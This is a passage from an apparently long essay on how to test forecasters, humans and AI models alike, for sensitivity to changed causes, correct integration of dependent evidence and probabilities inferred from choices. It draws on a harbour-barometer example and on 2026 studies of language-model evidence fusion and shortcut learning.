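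Kandula and Shaman (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. They corrected each estimate with a model that used the search estimates and the official figures from the previous three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% over five flu seasons, and by 80% in the 2012–13 season, when the original errors were largest. The correction made the system useful again, but did not make it respond to changes in the causes. It used recent outcomes to adjust estimates that were too high, and would have worked the same way whatever the reason for the error.

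### Changes nobody announced

People also fail after changes they know nothing about. Even an experienced meteorologist who did not see the child push the needle will forecast a storm with a probability of 0.659. One could object that the second criterion is therefore stricter for animals and machines than for people, or that no forecaster could meet it.

The test is fair only if the forecaster can observe the change or someone announces it, so the meteorologist's forecast does not count as a failure. At most, a forecaster should allow for how often such changes happen. If children secretly push the needle down on 1% of days, the right forecast after any low reading is 0.650, including on the days they push it.

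Richens and Everitt's theorem includes this condition by assuming that the agent knows which shift has occurred. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but has not seen its effects on this ward, and must use medical knowledge to work out how it changes what each symptom indicates. The experiments on transition revaluation in people were fair in the same way, because the players saw the changed steps before they chose again.

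A forecaster may not notice a change that the experimenter makes. A dog in the harbour office could watch the child's hand without noticing that the needle had moved. Some other response should therefore show that the forecaster registered the change before an unchanged forecast counts as a failure, just as the study of dogs and tunnels first checked that the dogs had learned the colours. For a program, the change has to reach its inputs. In some of Christou and colleagues' tests with simulated pendulums, the part of the program that computes the motion does not receive the changed length or mass, so poor forecasts in those tests would not show that it lacks a causal model.

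Whether Google Flu Trends meets this criterion depends on whether the forecaster is the formula alone or the formula and the staff who ran it. The formula received only counts of searches, so it could not detect that the search page had changed. Google's staff knew about the changes and could also compare the estimates with the CDC's reports. The failure to adjust therefore belongs to the formula and the staff together, since they had the information the forecast needed.

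## Third criterion: adding up independent evidence without counting it twice

The third criterion is the integration of independent evidence. A forecast should change when a cue adds new information about the event, but not when it only repeats information the forecaster has already used. Someone could meet the first two criteria and fail this one. For example, a harbour master might treat every barometer as a sign of air pressure and disregard any that a child has pushed, yet grow more certain of a storm each time a colleague repeats the same reading.

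### Multiplying the odds

The harbour master can also ask the fishing boats whether there is a long swell at sea. Suppose that a swell, like a low reading, occurs on 90% of storm days and 20% of other days, so it too has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Suppose also that, among storm days, the swell is equally common after low and high readings, and that the same holds among calm days. The two cues are then conditionally independent given the storm, so the chance of getting both is the product of the separate chances:

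P(both | storm) / P(both | no storm) = (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25.

The low reading raises the odds of a storm from 0.43 (a probability of 0.3) to 1.93 (0.659), and the swell raises them to 8.68 (0.897). Counting days gives the same answer. In 1,000 days, both signs appear on 243 storm days and 28 calm ones, so the probability of a storm when both appear is 243/271, or 0.897. If the reading is low but there is no swell, the odds are 0.43 × 4.5 × 0.125, which gives a probability of 0.194.

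Suppose the second sign is a logbook where a clerk copies the barometer reading. The log shows "low" whenever the barometer does, so seeing both is as probable as seeing one, and the forecast should stay at 0.659. A harbour master who multiplies the odds by 4.5 again will reach 0.897 with no new information. Making this mistake every day, after high readings as well as low ones, raises the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.145, which loses more than a quarter of the barometer's improvement on the base rate.

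Two signs together can also be stronger evidence than the product of their separate likelihood ratios suggests. This happens, for example, if a storm needs both low pressure and a warm sea, and the two never occur together on a calm day. Multiplying the ratios is correct only when the cues are conditionally independent.

### Two barometers in one room

A second barometer nearly duplicates the first, but each makes its own errors. Suppose the pressure is low on 40% of days, and that storms occur on 70.8% of those days and 2.8% of the others. Each barometer is right about the pressure 95% of the time. These figures reproduce the harbour's records, including the forecast of 0.659 after one low reading.

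When both barometers read low, the harbour master can be 99.6% sure that the pressure is low, and the storm forecast should rise to 0.706. A thousand more barometers could not raise the forecast above 0.708, because they would only confirm the pressure, and the weather remains uncertain at any given pressure. Multiplying the odds would again give 0.897.

If one barometer reads low and the other high, their evidence about the pressure cancels out. The forecast should then return to 0.3, but multiplying would give 0.194.

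### How many independent reports a group is worth

For numerical estimates there is a simple formula for this overlap. Suppose k colleagues each estimate tomorrow's wave height. Their errors are normally distributed with the same variance v, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of the estimates has an error variance of v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The average of n independent estimates would have a variance of v/n. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

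n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With three colleagues, it works out like this:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Effective number of estimates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1 |

However many colleagues contribute, the effective number of independent estimates cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two colleagues' estimates. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred estimates count as no more than 3.3 independent ones.

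The formula requires the correlation, which may not be clear from the reports alone. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this with two reports that both answer yes to a question with even odds. Each report has a 70% chance of being right. If the second is a copy of the first, the correct probability of yes is 0.7, but if the two err independently, it is 0.845. A forecaster who sees only the reports has the same input in both cases, so any fixed answer must be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them.

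Bara also had copies of a small language model estimate the revenue of fictional companies from memos, each of which contained its own error. A method that treated the estimates as independent produced ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. They did so 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26.3% with 32 estimates from the same memo. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, they did so 92.7% of the time, as did the ranges from a method that accounted for the sources.

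The copies of the model also tended to misread a memo in the same way, with a correlation of about 0.72 between their reading errors. Including the memo's own error raises the overall correlation to about 0.81, so the 32 estimates provided only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

Similar wording was a poor guide to whether reports shared a source. Bara grouped the reports by how similar their written explanations were. Changing only the style of the explanations changed the apparent number of sources by 1.4 on average, whereas a fourfold change in the real number changed the apparent number by 0.04.

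### The double-counting experiment

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests whether language models give partly dependent reports the right weight. Each case has a hidden state, either 0 or 1, and the prior probability of 1 is 25%, 50% or 75%. Each of two sources has its own reading of the state and issues three reports of that reading, which may contain errors. A source's reading is like the air pressure in the harbour, and its reports are like barometers.

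Each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the dependence δ, the correlation between whether two reports from the same source are right. When δ is 0, the reports err independently despite sharing a source label, and when δ is 1, they are always identical. The prompt gave the prior, the reliability, the dependence and the source of each report, so every case had an exact correct answer.

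The table gives the number of independent reports that would be as strong evidence as three agreeing reports from one source. The last column gives the correct probability when all six reports indicate 1 and the prior is 50%.

| Dependence (δ) | Exact worth | Worth by the formula for normal errors | Correct probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.976 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.892 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 0.829 |
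| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.775 |

Because these reports are yes-or-no answers, the formula for normal errors slightly overcounts the evidence between the endpoints. If a source's reports split two to one, the majority answer counts as exactly one report.

Four models answered 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of dependence. Shao and colleagues scored the answers by mismatch, the squared difference between the model's probability and the exact one. Mismatch is the avoidable part of the expected Brier score.

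Without special instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect, with answers within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 and 2,975 cases respectively. They therefore met the third criterion when the prompt told them how the reports depended on one another.

Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. As dependence rose, it treated three reports as worth 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 independent ones, so its largest error came when two of the three were redundant. GPT-6 Luna repeated the prior in 1,578 of its 2,972 valid answers and gave the reports too little weight in many of the others.

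These two models ran with their reasoning modes off, so poor arithmetic could explain some of their errors. Haiku could still write out some working before it answered. The researchers later reran 998 of the cases with an instruction not to show any reasoning, and the number of nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75.

### Why "count each source once" made good forecasts worse

A common remedy for double counting is to tell a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues asked the models to use only the earliest of each source's three reports. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave forecasts within 0.001 of this rule's result in all 2,976 cases. When the reports were independent, following the rule raised their mismatch by 0.044, about a third of the Brier score that even a perfect forecaster would get in those cases.

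The rule made them discard four of the six reports, all of which contained new information. With six agreeing reports and an even prior, the rule gives a probability of 0.775 instead of the correct 0.976. The loss shrank as dependence rose and disappeared at δ = 1, where the later reports were redundant.

The effect on Haiku reversed between a δ of 0.3 and 0.6:

| Dependence (δ) | Mismatch of the rule itself | Haiku without the rule | Haiku with the rule |
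|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0441 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| 0.3 | 0.0230 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 |
| 0.6 | 0.0123 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |

When told to use the rule, Haiku usually followed it closely, so its error was nearly the same as the rule's. Without that instruction, its answers got worse as the reports became more dependent, because counting extra reports does more harm when they contain less new information. The rule became more accurate over the same range, so using it made Haiku's answers worse at low dependence and better at high dependence.

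Luna improved by 0.014 when the reports were independent, though it almost never followed the rule. In the 415 cases where the rule's answer differed from the prior, Luna gave the rule's answer once. The instruction seems to have helped by moving some of Luna's answers away from the prior. At the other levels, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

Following a rule against double counting is therefore poor evidence of good integration. Taking the majority answer from each source discards less information, and would have a mismatch of 0.019 with independent reports. But it still discards information whenever a source's agreeing reports are not exact copies.

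The researchers also tested integration more directly by replacing one report with a new report from the same source, a verbatim copy, or a paraphrase. The new report moved the estimates of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by the correct amount, and the copy and the paraphrase had nearly the same effect. Haiku overreacted to the new report, and Luna showed no reliable reaction.

### Recognising a shared source and allowing for it

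Readers are rarely told how correlated news reports are. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 news articles and found that 18.9% had near-copies at other outlets. They also asked four older models to judge claims about invented people, so that the models had little to go on besides the supplied reports. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of false claims when one outlet carried the report and 71% when three outlets carried identical copies. For phi4, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. With ten copies, the rates fell to 44% and 50%, so the models were not simply multiplying odds.

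A note that the copies came from one wire story made no reliable difference to either model. But Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the note, although it had accepted 64% of them when given a single report. This was an overcorrection, because copies add no evidence and should leave the acceptance rate the same as for one report. The overcorrection was much smaller when the models could also answer "unsure", because Gemini then accepted only 11% of claims backed by a single report.

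A model may also recognise that papers share a source and still fail to allow for it. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using medical papers because one clinical trial often produces several. In one case, GPT-5.5 first read the main report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. It then correctly identified which of two further papers came from a separate trial all ten times. In a separate task, where it had to combine the evidence, it labelled a later paper from the original trial as independent support all five times.

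The same happened with two other treatments. GPT-5.5 handled exact repeats correctly but had difficulty with different papers from the same trial. For two further treatments, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced the error from four times in five to none, and the model still counted the separate trials. These are only a few medical cases, and repeating a question shows how stable an answer is but doesn't add a new case.

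In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found a similar gap in 13 models that chose between conflicting reports. Many models could identify the source with the better record almost every time. Swapping the two sources' records completely changed GPT-6 Sol's choices but did not change Qwen3.8-27B's. Making the evidence independent instead of shared shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. A small shift does not prove double counting, because these conflicts had no single correct answer and a model might reasonably have given more weight to another cue.

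People make the same mistake. In a 2019 experiment that Bara cites, Enke and Zimmermann found that people systematically neglect such correlations and count information from a common source more than once.

### Combining evidence on real questions

On real questions, a forecaster usually has to estimate both the likelihood ratios and the overlap between them. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried this with a language model that searched the web in several steps. After each search, the model rated how typical the results would be if the event was going to happen and if it was not. The ratio of the two ratings was the estimated likelihood ratio. Murphy raised each ratio to a power α, then multiplied them together. An α of 1 counts every search result in full, and an α of 0 ignores them all.

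On 80 questions, the best α was never above 0.35. The best version had a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting probabilities and 0.088 for a model that revised its probability after each search without a formula. Overlap between search results is one reason to discount them, but poor estimates of the ratios would also lower the best α. Murphy chose each α using the same 80 questions, so the formula might do even worse on new ones.

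A correct forecast may also owe little to the evidence the forecaster cites. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, built a backtest of 345 questions to check this. It limits searches to articles from before the forecast date and measures three things:

- Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly.
- Source precision is the share of its cited articles that also appear in a collection of relevant evidence assembled after the outcome.
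- Key-event recall is the share of the five most influential events, judged in hindsight, that appear in the model's own diagram of causes.

Chi and colleagues tested six models on a subset of 120 questions and left out any that a model might have seen answered in training. Models that relied on memory alone were right 58.7% of the time, and those that could search were right 68.8% of the time. Asking the models to draw a causal diagram in addition to searching reduced accuracy to 64.4%.

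When models drew diagrams without searching, their correct forecasts recovered 5.1% of the key events and their incorrect ones 4.7%. The causal story therefore had almost nothing to do with whether the answer was right. With both search and diagrams, the difference was larger:

| Forecasts with search and diagrams | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62.6% | 10.8% |
| Incorrect | 48.0% | 8.0% |

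Even the correct forecasts missed about nine in ten key events, partly because some of those events had not happened by the forecast date. The hindsight record is also imperfect. Human reviewers accepted 68% of the 492 events they checked and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date. A relevant article also counts against a model if the collection contains a different article about the same event.

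A model can also answer correctly from memory. Without search, GPT-5.4 was right on 69.2% of all the questions, but on only 52.7% of those that opened after its training data ended.

These measures can show that a correct forecast is poorly grounded, but they cannot detect double counting. A model could cite ten reprints of one relevant story, count them as ten separate confirmations, and still have perfect source precision.

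### Forecasters who ignore most cues

A good forecaster may ignore most of the available cues, as take-the-best does, so requiring integration may seem unfair. How much accuracy the forecaster loses depends on what the ignored cues would have added. With one barometer, the harbour master's expected Brier score is 0.121. Adding a second barometer in the same room would improve it to 0.111, while adding the swell instead would improve it to 0.072.

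The cost of wrong decisions is a more practical measure. For a skipper who loses 40 by staying in port and 100 in a storm at sea, asking the boats about the swell saves an average of 2.9 a day, because the skipper learns that some days with low barometer readings are safe for sailing. A second barometer saves about 0.5 a day. If asking the boats cost more than 2.9, the skipper would be right not to.

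The criterion should therefore apply only to cues that the forecaster already has and could use with little effort, without requiring a search for every cue. Someone who follows only the barometer cannot double count, but will give 0.659 after a low reading whether or not there is a swell. A fair test needs both copied and independent cues, because testing only copies would pass this forecaster, and testing only independent cues would pass one who multiplies the evidence from every cue.

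### What a failure shows

If a forecaster knows that two reports share a source but still counts both in full, it has not used that fact properly in its forecast. It may still use the fact elsewhere, as GPT-5.5 did when asked directly about the trials. It may also have made an arithmetic error. By Bara's proof, counting both in full is not a failure if the forecaster had no way of learning about the shared source.

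Double counting also does not show that a forecaster lacks a causal model or that its forecasts are useless. The harbour master who counts the copied reading twice still scores 0.145, much better than the 0.21 from always stating the base rate. Double counting makes forecasts too confident, which matters most for decisions that depend on the exact probability.

A predictor can avoid counting evidence twice without using inference. Associative learning can explain blocking, where animals learn little about a redundant cue. Similarly, a forecaster trained for years with two barometers could have learned to divide the weight between them.

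An evaluator can rule out this explanation by changing what the forecaster knows about the source of a familiar cue. Suppose the needle is low, the boats report a swell, and the forecast is 0.897. The harbour master then learns that today's crews hadn't looked at the sea and were only repeating the barometer reading from the radio. The forecast should return to 0.659, even though nobody in the harbour has ever seen what follows such a report.

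## How to test the three criteria in a system that does not report forecasts

Suppose the harbour town installs a dispatch program that decides each morning whether the supply boat sails or waits a day. The program receives barometer readings, messages from fishing boats and a camera view of the harbour office, and its only output is "sail" or "wait". An evaluator can explain almost any decision afterwards. If the program waits on a day when a child has pushed the needle to "low", it may have followed the needle. Alternatively, it may have put the chance of a storm at only 0.3 and waited because it avoids even a modest risk of storms. The evaluator therefore has to work out in advance which decisions to expect under each explanation.

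### Stating the claim before the test

A testable claim names the event, the available cues, the changes the evaluator will make, the response each hypothesis predicts and the result that would refute the claim. For sensitivity to changed causes, it might read like this:

- Event: a storm in the harbour before nightfall.
- Cues: the barometer reading and the camera view. The boats send no messages.
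- Changes: a child pushes the needle to "low" in front of the camera. On comparison days the needle reads low by itself, and the child only polishes the glass.
- Predictions: if the program follows the needle, its storm probability stays at 0.659 after the push. If it works from causes, the probability falls to 0.3. Both hypotheses predict 0.659 after the polishing.
- Refutation: the claim that the program adjusts to changed causes fails if its probability after the push is above 0.48, halfway between the two predictions, on days when it registered the push.

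The cut-off also needs to be set in advance, because choosing it later can inflate the result. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) trained a classifier to predict which physics problems would make a language model unstable, and they defined "unstable" before training. In one run the classifier scored 0.731 with that definition, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A looser or stricter definition could have raised the score to as much as 0.782. However, they reported the best result from 28 layers of the network, and they acknowledge that their margins of error do not account for this choice.

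### Finding the probability behind a choice

Let c be the cost of waiting and L the cost of being caught in a storm. If the program's storm probability is p, sailing has an expected cost of pL. A program that minimises expected cost therefore waits when pL is greater than c, which means when

p > c/L.

The evaluator can keep L at 100 and vary c. If the program waits when waiting costs 60 and sails when it costs 70, its probability is between 0.6 and 0.7. If the evaluator starts at 50 and halves the remaining range after each choice, seven choices locate the probability to within 0.01. This is easier with a program than with an animal, because the evaluator can restart the program with the same evidence and a different cost.

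Many tests need less precision. After the push, the two hypotheses predict 0.659 and 0.3, so the evaluator can set c to 48 and see whether the program waits. If the program picks the wrong option one time in ten and its errors are independent, the majority of five choices will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

The formula depends on what waiting costs. If a storm would have cancelled the trip anyway, waiting costs nothing on stormy days, and the program should wait when p is greater than c/(c + L). With c at 40 and L at 100, this lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.29.

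*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models at nine cost ratios, from 0.1 to 0.9. Each model received a table of past cases and had to choose a label for a new one. A model with a stable probability should change its choice only once as the ratio rises. The results table shows how often models did this, first when the past cases listed only outcomes and then when they also listed five yes-or-no features.

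| Model | Outcomes only | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 100% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71.4% | 44.5% |

When a model changes its choice several times across cost ratios, its choices do not identify a single probability. This may happen because the model makes a new forecast on each run. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting the system reason once, saving its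 state, and presenting every cost ratio from that state.

### Checking what the system wants

The method assumes that the system uses the stated costs and no others, and that it is risk-neutral. Suppose the dispatch program assigns a storm twice the cost the evaluator stated. After the push, it correctly gives a storm a probability of 0.3, but it chooses to wait whenever waiting costs less than 60. The evaluator infers a probability of 0.6 and wrongly concludes that the program is following the needle.

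To detect this, the evaluator can offer the same costs with known odds. For example, the boat meets a storm if a ball drawn from a bag is red, and 30 of the 100 balls are red. If the program again switches at 60 instead of 30, the evaluator knows to halve the program's implied probabilities. Repeating this with 10 and 50 red balls would show whether the factor is constant.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar control by giving GPT-5.5 the probability and asking only for the decision. With medium reasoning, it reliably made the choice that minimised expected cost. Without reasoning, it did so only 87% to 90% of the time, so some of its poor choices were probably due to trouble with the costs rather than a poor forecast.

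The models also stated probabilities, so the loss from bad decisions could be divided into the part due to errors in the stated probability and the part due to choices that did not match it. With three features, GPT-5.5 without reasoning had an average loss of 0.029, where 1 is the largest possible loss. Errors in the stated probability accounted for 0.007 and mismatched choices for 0.022. An evaluator who saw only the choices would have attributed the whole loss to the forecasts.

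Another check is to present the same decision in different ways. Smolin and Wilder told models to act above a given probability, gave them penalties for each kind of error, or offered them a bet. They matched the numbers so that a risk-neutral decision-maker would act identically in all three cases. For example, acting above a probability of one third is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability, which could be risk aversion. Such differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted.

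These experiments covered kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science studies. For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 responses and tested whether a single number, inferred from some of them, could predict the others. For the most capable models, the number predicted them well, even when the decision was presented in a way that the researchers had left out of the fitting. This supports treating a system's choices as expressions of one forecast, but it does not show how the system arrived at that forecast, because an association could also produce a single number.

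A system can learn to choose well without forming a forecast it can use elsewhere. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, by rewarding good decisions about hail warnings. Its average loss fell by 0.184, but the part due to its stated probabilities fell by only 0.020. When it had to state a probability before deciding, the improvement shrank to 0.032. Similar training on another task carried over to cost ratios that were not in the training data, so the model had not just memorised a choice for each ratio. An evaluator may therefore infer a probability from one kind of decision that the system does not use for another.

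### Scoring the adjustment

Once the evaluator has a probability from before and after a change, the adjustment score is

(actual move) / (correct move).

After the push, the correct move is from 0.659 to 0.3, a fall of 0.359. A system that goes to 0.5 has fallen by 0.159, so it scores 0.159/0.359 = 0.44. A score of 0 means it did not adjust, 1 means it adjusted by the right amount, and more than 1 means it went too far. A negative score means it moved in the wrong direction.

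The evaluator should report the two probabilities along with the score. A system that starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.3 scores 1.39, which looks like overreaction even though its final forecast is right and the mistake was in its starting forecast.

The score also becomes unreliable when the correct move is small. A second barometer in the same room should raise the forecast only from 0.659 to 0.706, so an error of 0.02 in measuring the system's final probability would change its score by 0.43. When the correct move is zero, as with a copied reading, calculating the score would mean dividing by zero, so the evaluator should report the error itself. If a clerk copies the reading into a log and the system moves from 0.659 to 0.897 in response, the error is 0.238.

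When the cost ratios are far apart, very different scores can fit the same choices. Suppose the choices show only that the probability was between 0.6 and 0.7 before the push and between 0.4 and 0.5 afterwards. The probability could have fallen by anything from 0.1 to 0.3, so the score could be anything from 0.28 to 0.84.

Reasonable people can also disagree about the correct move. In Sun and colleagues' test, the probability depended only on how many features were present, but the models had to infer this from the table. Some may have used only the past cases with exactly the same features as the new one. When the researchers scored the five-feature cases against that alternative, the average loss fell by 25%, so part of the apparent error came from a different, defensible reading of the evidence.

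### Three forecasters that agree on ordinary days

Three imaginary versions of the dispatch program show why one test is not enough. On ordinary days, all three receive only the barometer reading and give the same probabilities.

- The needle-follower has separate links from the barometer to each of its decisions. It ignores the boats and the log.
- The evidence-adder combines every sign into one estimate of the chance of a storm, multiplying the odds by each sign's usual likelihood ratio wherever the sign came from.
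- The causal forecaster represents how air pressure, storms and people produce each sign.

To test abstraction, the evaluator teaches each program a new sign, as in the chimpanzee example. The evaluator covers the barometer and trains each program until its choices about sailing imply a storm probability of 0.6 when a lamp is lit. With the lamp lit, each program then decides whether to double the mooring lines, which this training did not cover. The table gives the storm probability implied by that decision.

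| Situation | Correct | Needle-follower | Evidence-adder | Causal forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reading, ordinary day | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.659 |
| High reading, ordinary day | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Lamp lit, decision about mooring lines | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Child pushes needle to low | 0.3 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.3 |
| Low reading, also copied in the log | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.897 | 0.659 |
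| Low reading, and boats report a swell | 0.897 | 0.659 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The evidence-adder passes the abstraction test but fails the push. The needle-follower gives the right answer for the copied reading only because it ignores the log, and the swell reveals this. The costs have to suit each test. If c is 48, both 0.659 and 0.897 lead to waiting, so the copied reading doesn't visibly change anyone's choice. If c is 78, the evidence-adder waits and the other two sail.

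### How a simple rule can imitate planning

A forecaster can also pass a test by learning the regularities of the test itself. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed this with simulated players of the two-step task, which researchers often use to separate planning from model-free learning. A player chooses action A or B. Action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, but on 30% of rounds each action leads to the other state. The player then makes a second choice, which earns a reward with a probability that drifts over time.

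As in Keramati and colleagues' game, a win after a single rare step should make a planner switch its first choice and a model-free player repeat it. The standard analysis therefore measures how often players repeat their first choice. Researchers take it as a sign of planning if rewards make repetition more likely after common steps and less likely after rare ones.

Planning barely helps in this game. The best simulated planner won 55.7% of rounds and the best model-free player 55.8%, while random choices won 50%. Animals may not plan when it helps so little, so Akam and colleagues studied a simpler version. In it, the usual step occurs 80% of the time and there is no second choice. One state gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 rounds. The planner won 64.9% of rounds in this version and the model-free player 59.4%.

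In the new version, the standard analysis made the model-free player appear to plan, although its learning rule ignored whether a step was common or rare. When the player chose the better action, it usually already had a strong preference for it, and so would probably repeat that choice whatever happened next. After the better action, 80% of rounds end in a common step with a reward or a rare step without one, compared with only 20% after the worse action. Those two kinds of round therefore contained more choices that the player was going to repeat anyway.

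Adding a term for whether the player's last choice was the better one removed the false sign of planning, but it also reduced the genuine sign in the planner by about a third. When the chances of reward drifted gradually, the term had to include how much better that choice was.

Even the corrected analysis failed on two other simulated players. One of them, the "reward-as-cue" player, uses the result of the last round as a signal. It chooses A after a reward in state a or a failure in state b, and B after a failure in state a or a reward in state b. It never considers where an action leads. In the simpler version of the task, the last result correctly indicates the better state 80% of the time, so a player following these four rules wins about 60% of rounds, slightly more than an ordinary model-free learner.

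We can distinguish the reward-as-cue player from a planner by looking at more than the last round. A planner's choices depend on many earlier rounds, with older ones counting less, while the reward-as-cue player's choices depend only on the last one.

The "latent-state" player is harder to detect. It uses all its past results to estimate which state is currently better, then chooses the action it has linked to that state. Inferring a hidden state is something the first criterion requires, but this player does not work out what its actions will lead to. It won about as often as the planner and looked like the planner on both the corrected analysis and the analysis of earlier rounds. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting a full model of each player and checking which fitted better. They had 100,000 simulated rounds for each player, while people usually play about 200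 and may also mix strategies.

This problem probably doesn't affect most human results, because researchers usually explain the game to people, who then play too few rounds to discover such rules. Animals and many AI systems train for much longer, and the AI systems may be given thousands of versions of a test during training.

Akam and colleagues suggest changing the steps as well as the rewards, so that A sometimes leads mostly to state b. In the simpler version, a latent-state player that always identified the better state would win 68% of rounds before such a reversal and 32% after it, until it learned new links. A planner could adjust as soon as it had seen the new steps.

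If reversals happen often, however, a player could learn a larger set of rules that covers them too. The response to the first reversal is therefore the most informative result, provided that the player has had a chance to observe the new steps. Similarly, if children pushed the needle in many of the dispatch program's training examples, the program may have learned a rule about children and needles, so the evaluator should also tamper in a way the program has not encountered before.

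### Details that provably do not matter

An evaluator who changes a supposedly irrelevant detail has to be sure that it is irrelevant. Mishra and colleagues address this with DECOY, a set of 155 groups of physics problems. Each group contains four versions of one problem that differ in a single detail. In most groups, a program solves the physical equation for the answer and checks that the detail does not appear in the solution. The correct answer therefore does not change, as with the polished glass.

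One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 metres per second, and mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, gave the correct answer of 36 joules whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the probability it assigned to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 between the smallest area and the largest, an effect that checking only the answers would have missed.

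The researchers counted a group as sensitive if changing the detail could reduce the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Qwen was sensitive on 50% of the 140 groups in the main analysis, and Llama-3.1-8B on 22.9%. Both models were sensitive on only 25 groups, so sensitivity depends on the model as well as the problem. The effect tended to be largest when an irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one group, the correct answer was a force of 18 newtons, and mentioning a wall's temperature reduced the probability of that answer most when the temperature was 18 °C.

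Some of the largest drops are hard to interpret. In a problem about torque, mentioning an unrelated torque of 6.9 next to the correct answer of 6.928 reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of more than 20,000. But Qwen answered all four versions of the problem wrong and never gave the correct answer a probability above 10⁻¹⁹. The drop shows that the number affected the model, but it is little evidence that the model lost confidence in an answer it believed.

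A third type of DECOY problem restates a quantity in other units, such as 0.2 kilowatts for 200 watts. The correct answer stays the same, but the solver must do an extra conversion, so becoming less certain is not the same fault as reacting to a floor area. All five groups of this type in the main analysis were sensitive. The researchers have not yet checked whether physicists would consider the added details irrelevant.

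DECOY measures only unwanted changes in the answer, so a model that gave the same answer to every problem would get a perfect score. A complete test would also change a detail that should affect the answer. For example, if the object's mass rises to 4 kg, the answer should rise to 72 joules. For the dispatch program, the polished glass and the pushed needle provide one change of each kind.

### Planted signals that stop working

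An evaluator can also plant a shortcut, so that they know exactly what following it would look like. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small networks to work through arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. During training, a planted signal always agreed with the final answer. In the test, the researchers broke that link and measured the shortcut rate, the share of problems where the network's answer matched the signal.

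In one design, an inner calculation produces a digit z. The network must raise z to the fourth power, keep the last digit, and add a second number. The researchers chose the second number so that the answer always equaled z. If z is 3, the fourth power is 81, which ends in 1, and the second number is 2, so the answer is 3. A network could do the arithmetic or just copy the 3 from earlier in its working. If the test changes the second number to 5, the correct answer is 6, but copying still gives 3.

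Yang and colleagues compared networks that could see all their earlier working with "recursive" networks, which saw only the part of the problem they were solving at that moment. The planted signal was visible only to the first kind. Both kinds scored at least 90% on new problems in which the signal still worked. After the link was broken, the results for four of the six designs were:

| Planted signal | Accuracy, all working visible | Shortcut rate, all working visible | Accuracy, recursive |
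|---|---|---|---|
| Digit from an inner calculation | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Number passed between hidden steps | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Whether the answer falls at an odd or even position | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The shortcut rate is more informative than low accuracy, because a network making errors for other reasons would seldom match the planted digit. In the last row, however, the shortcut rate adds nothing, because the only possible answers are true and false and the signal is always wrong in the test, so every error matches it. Planted signals therefore work best when there are at least three possible answers.

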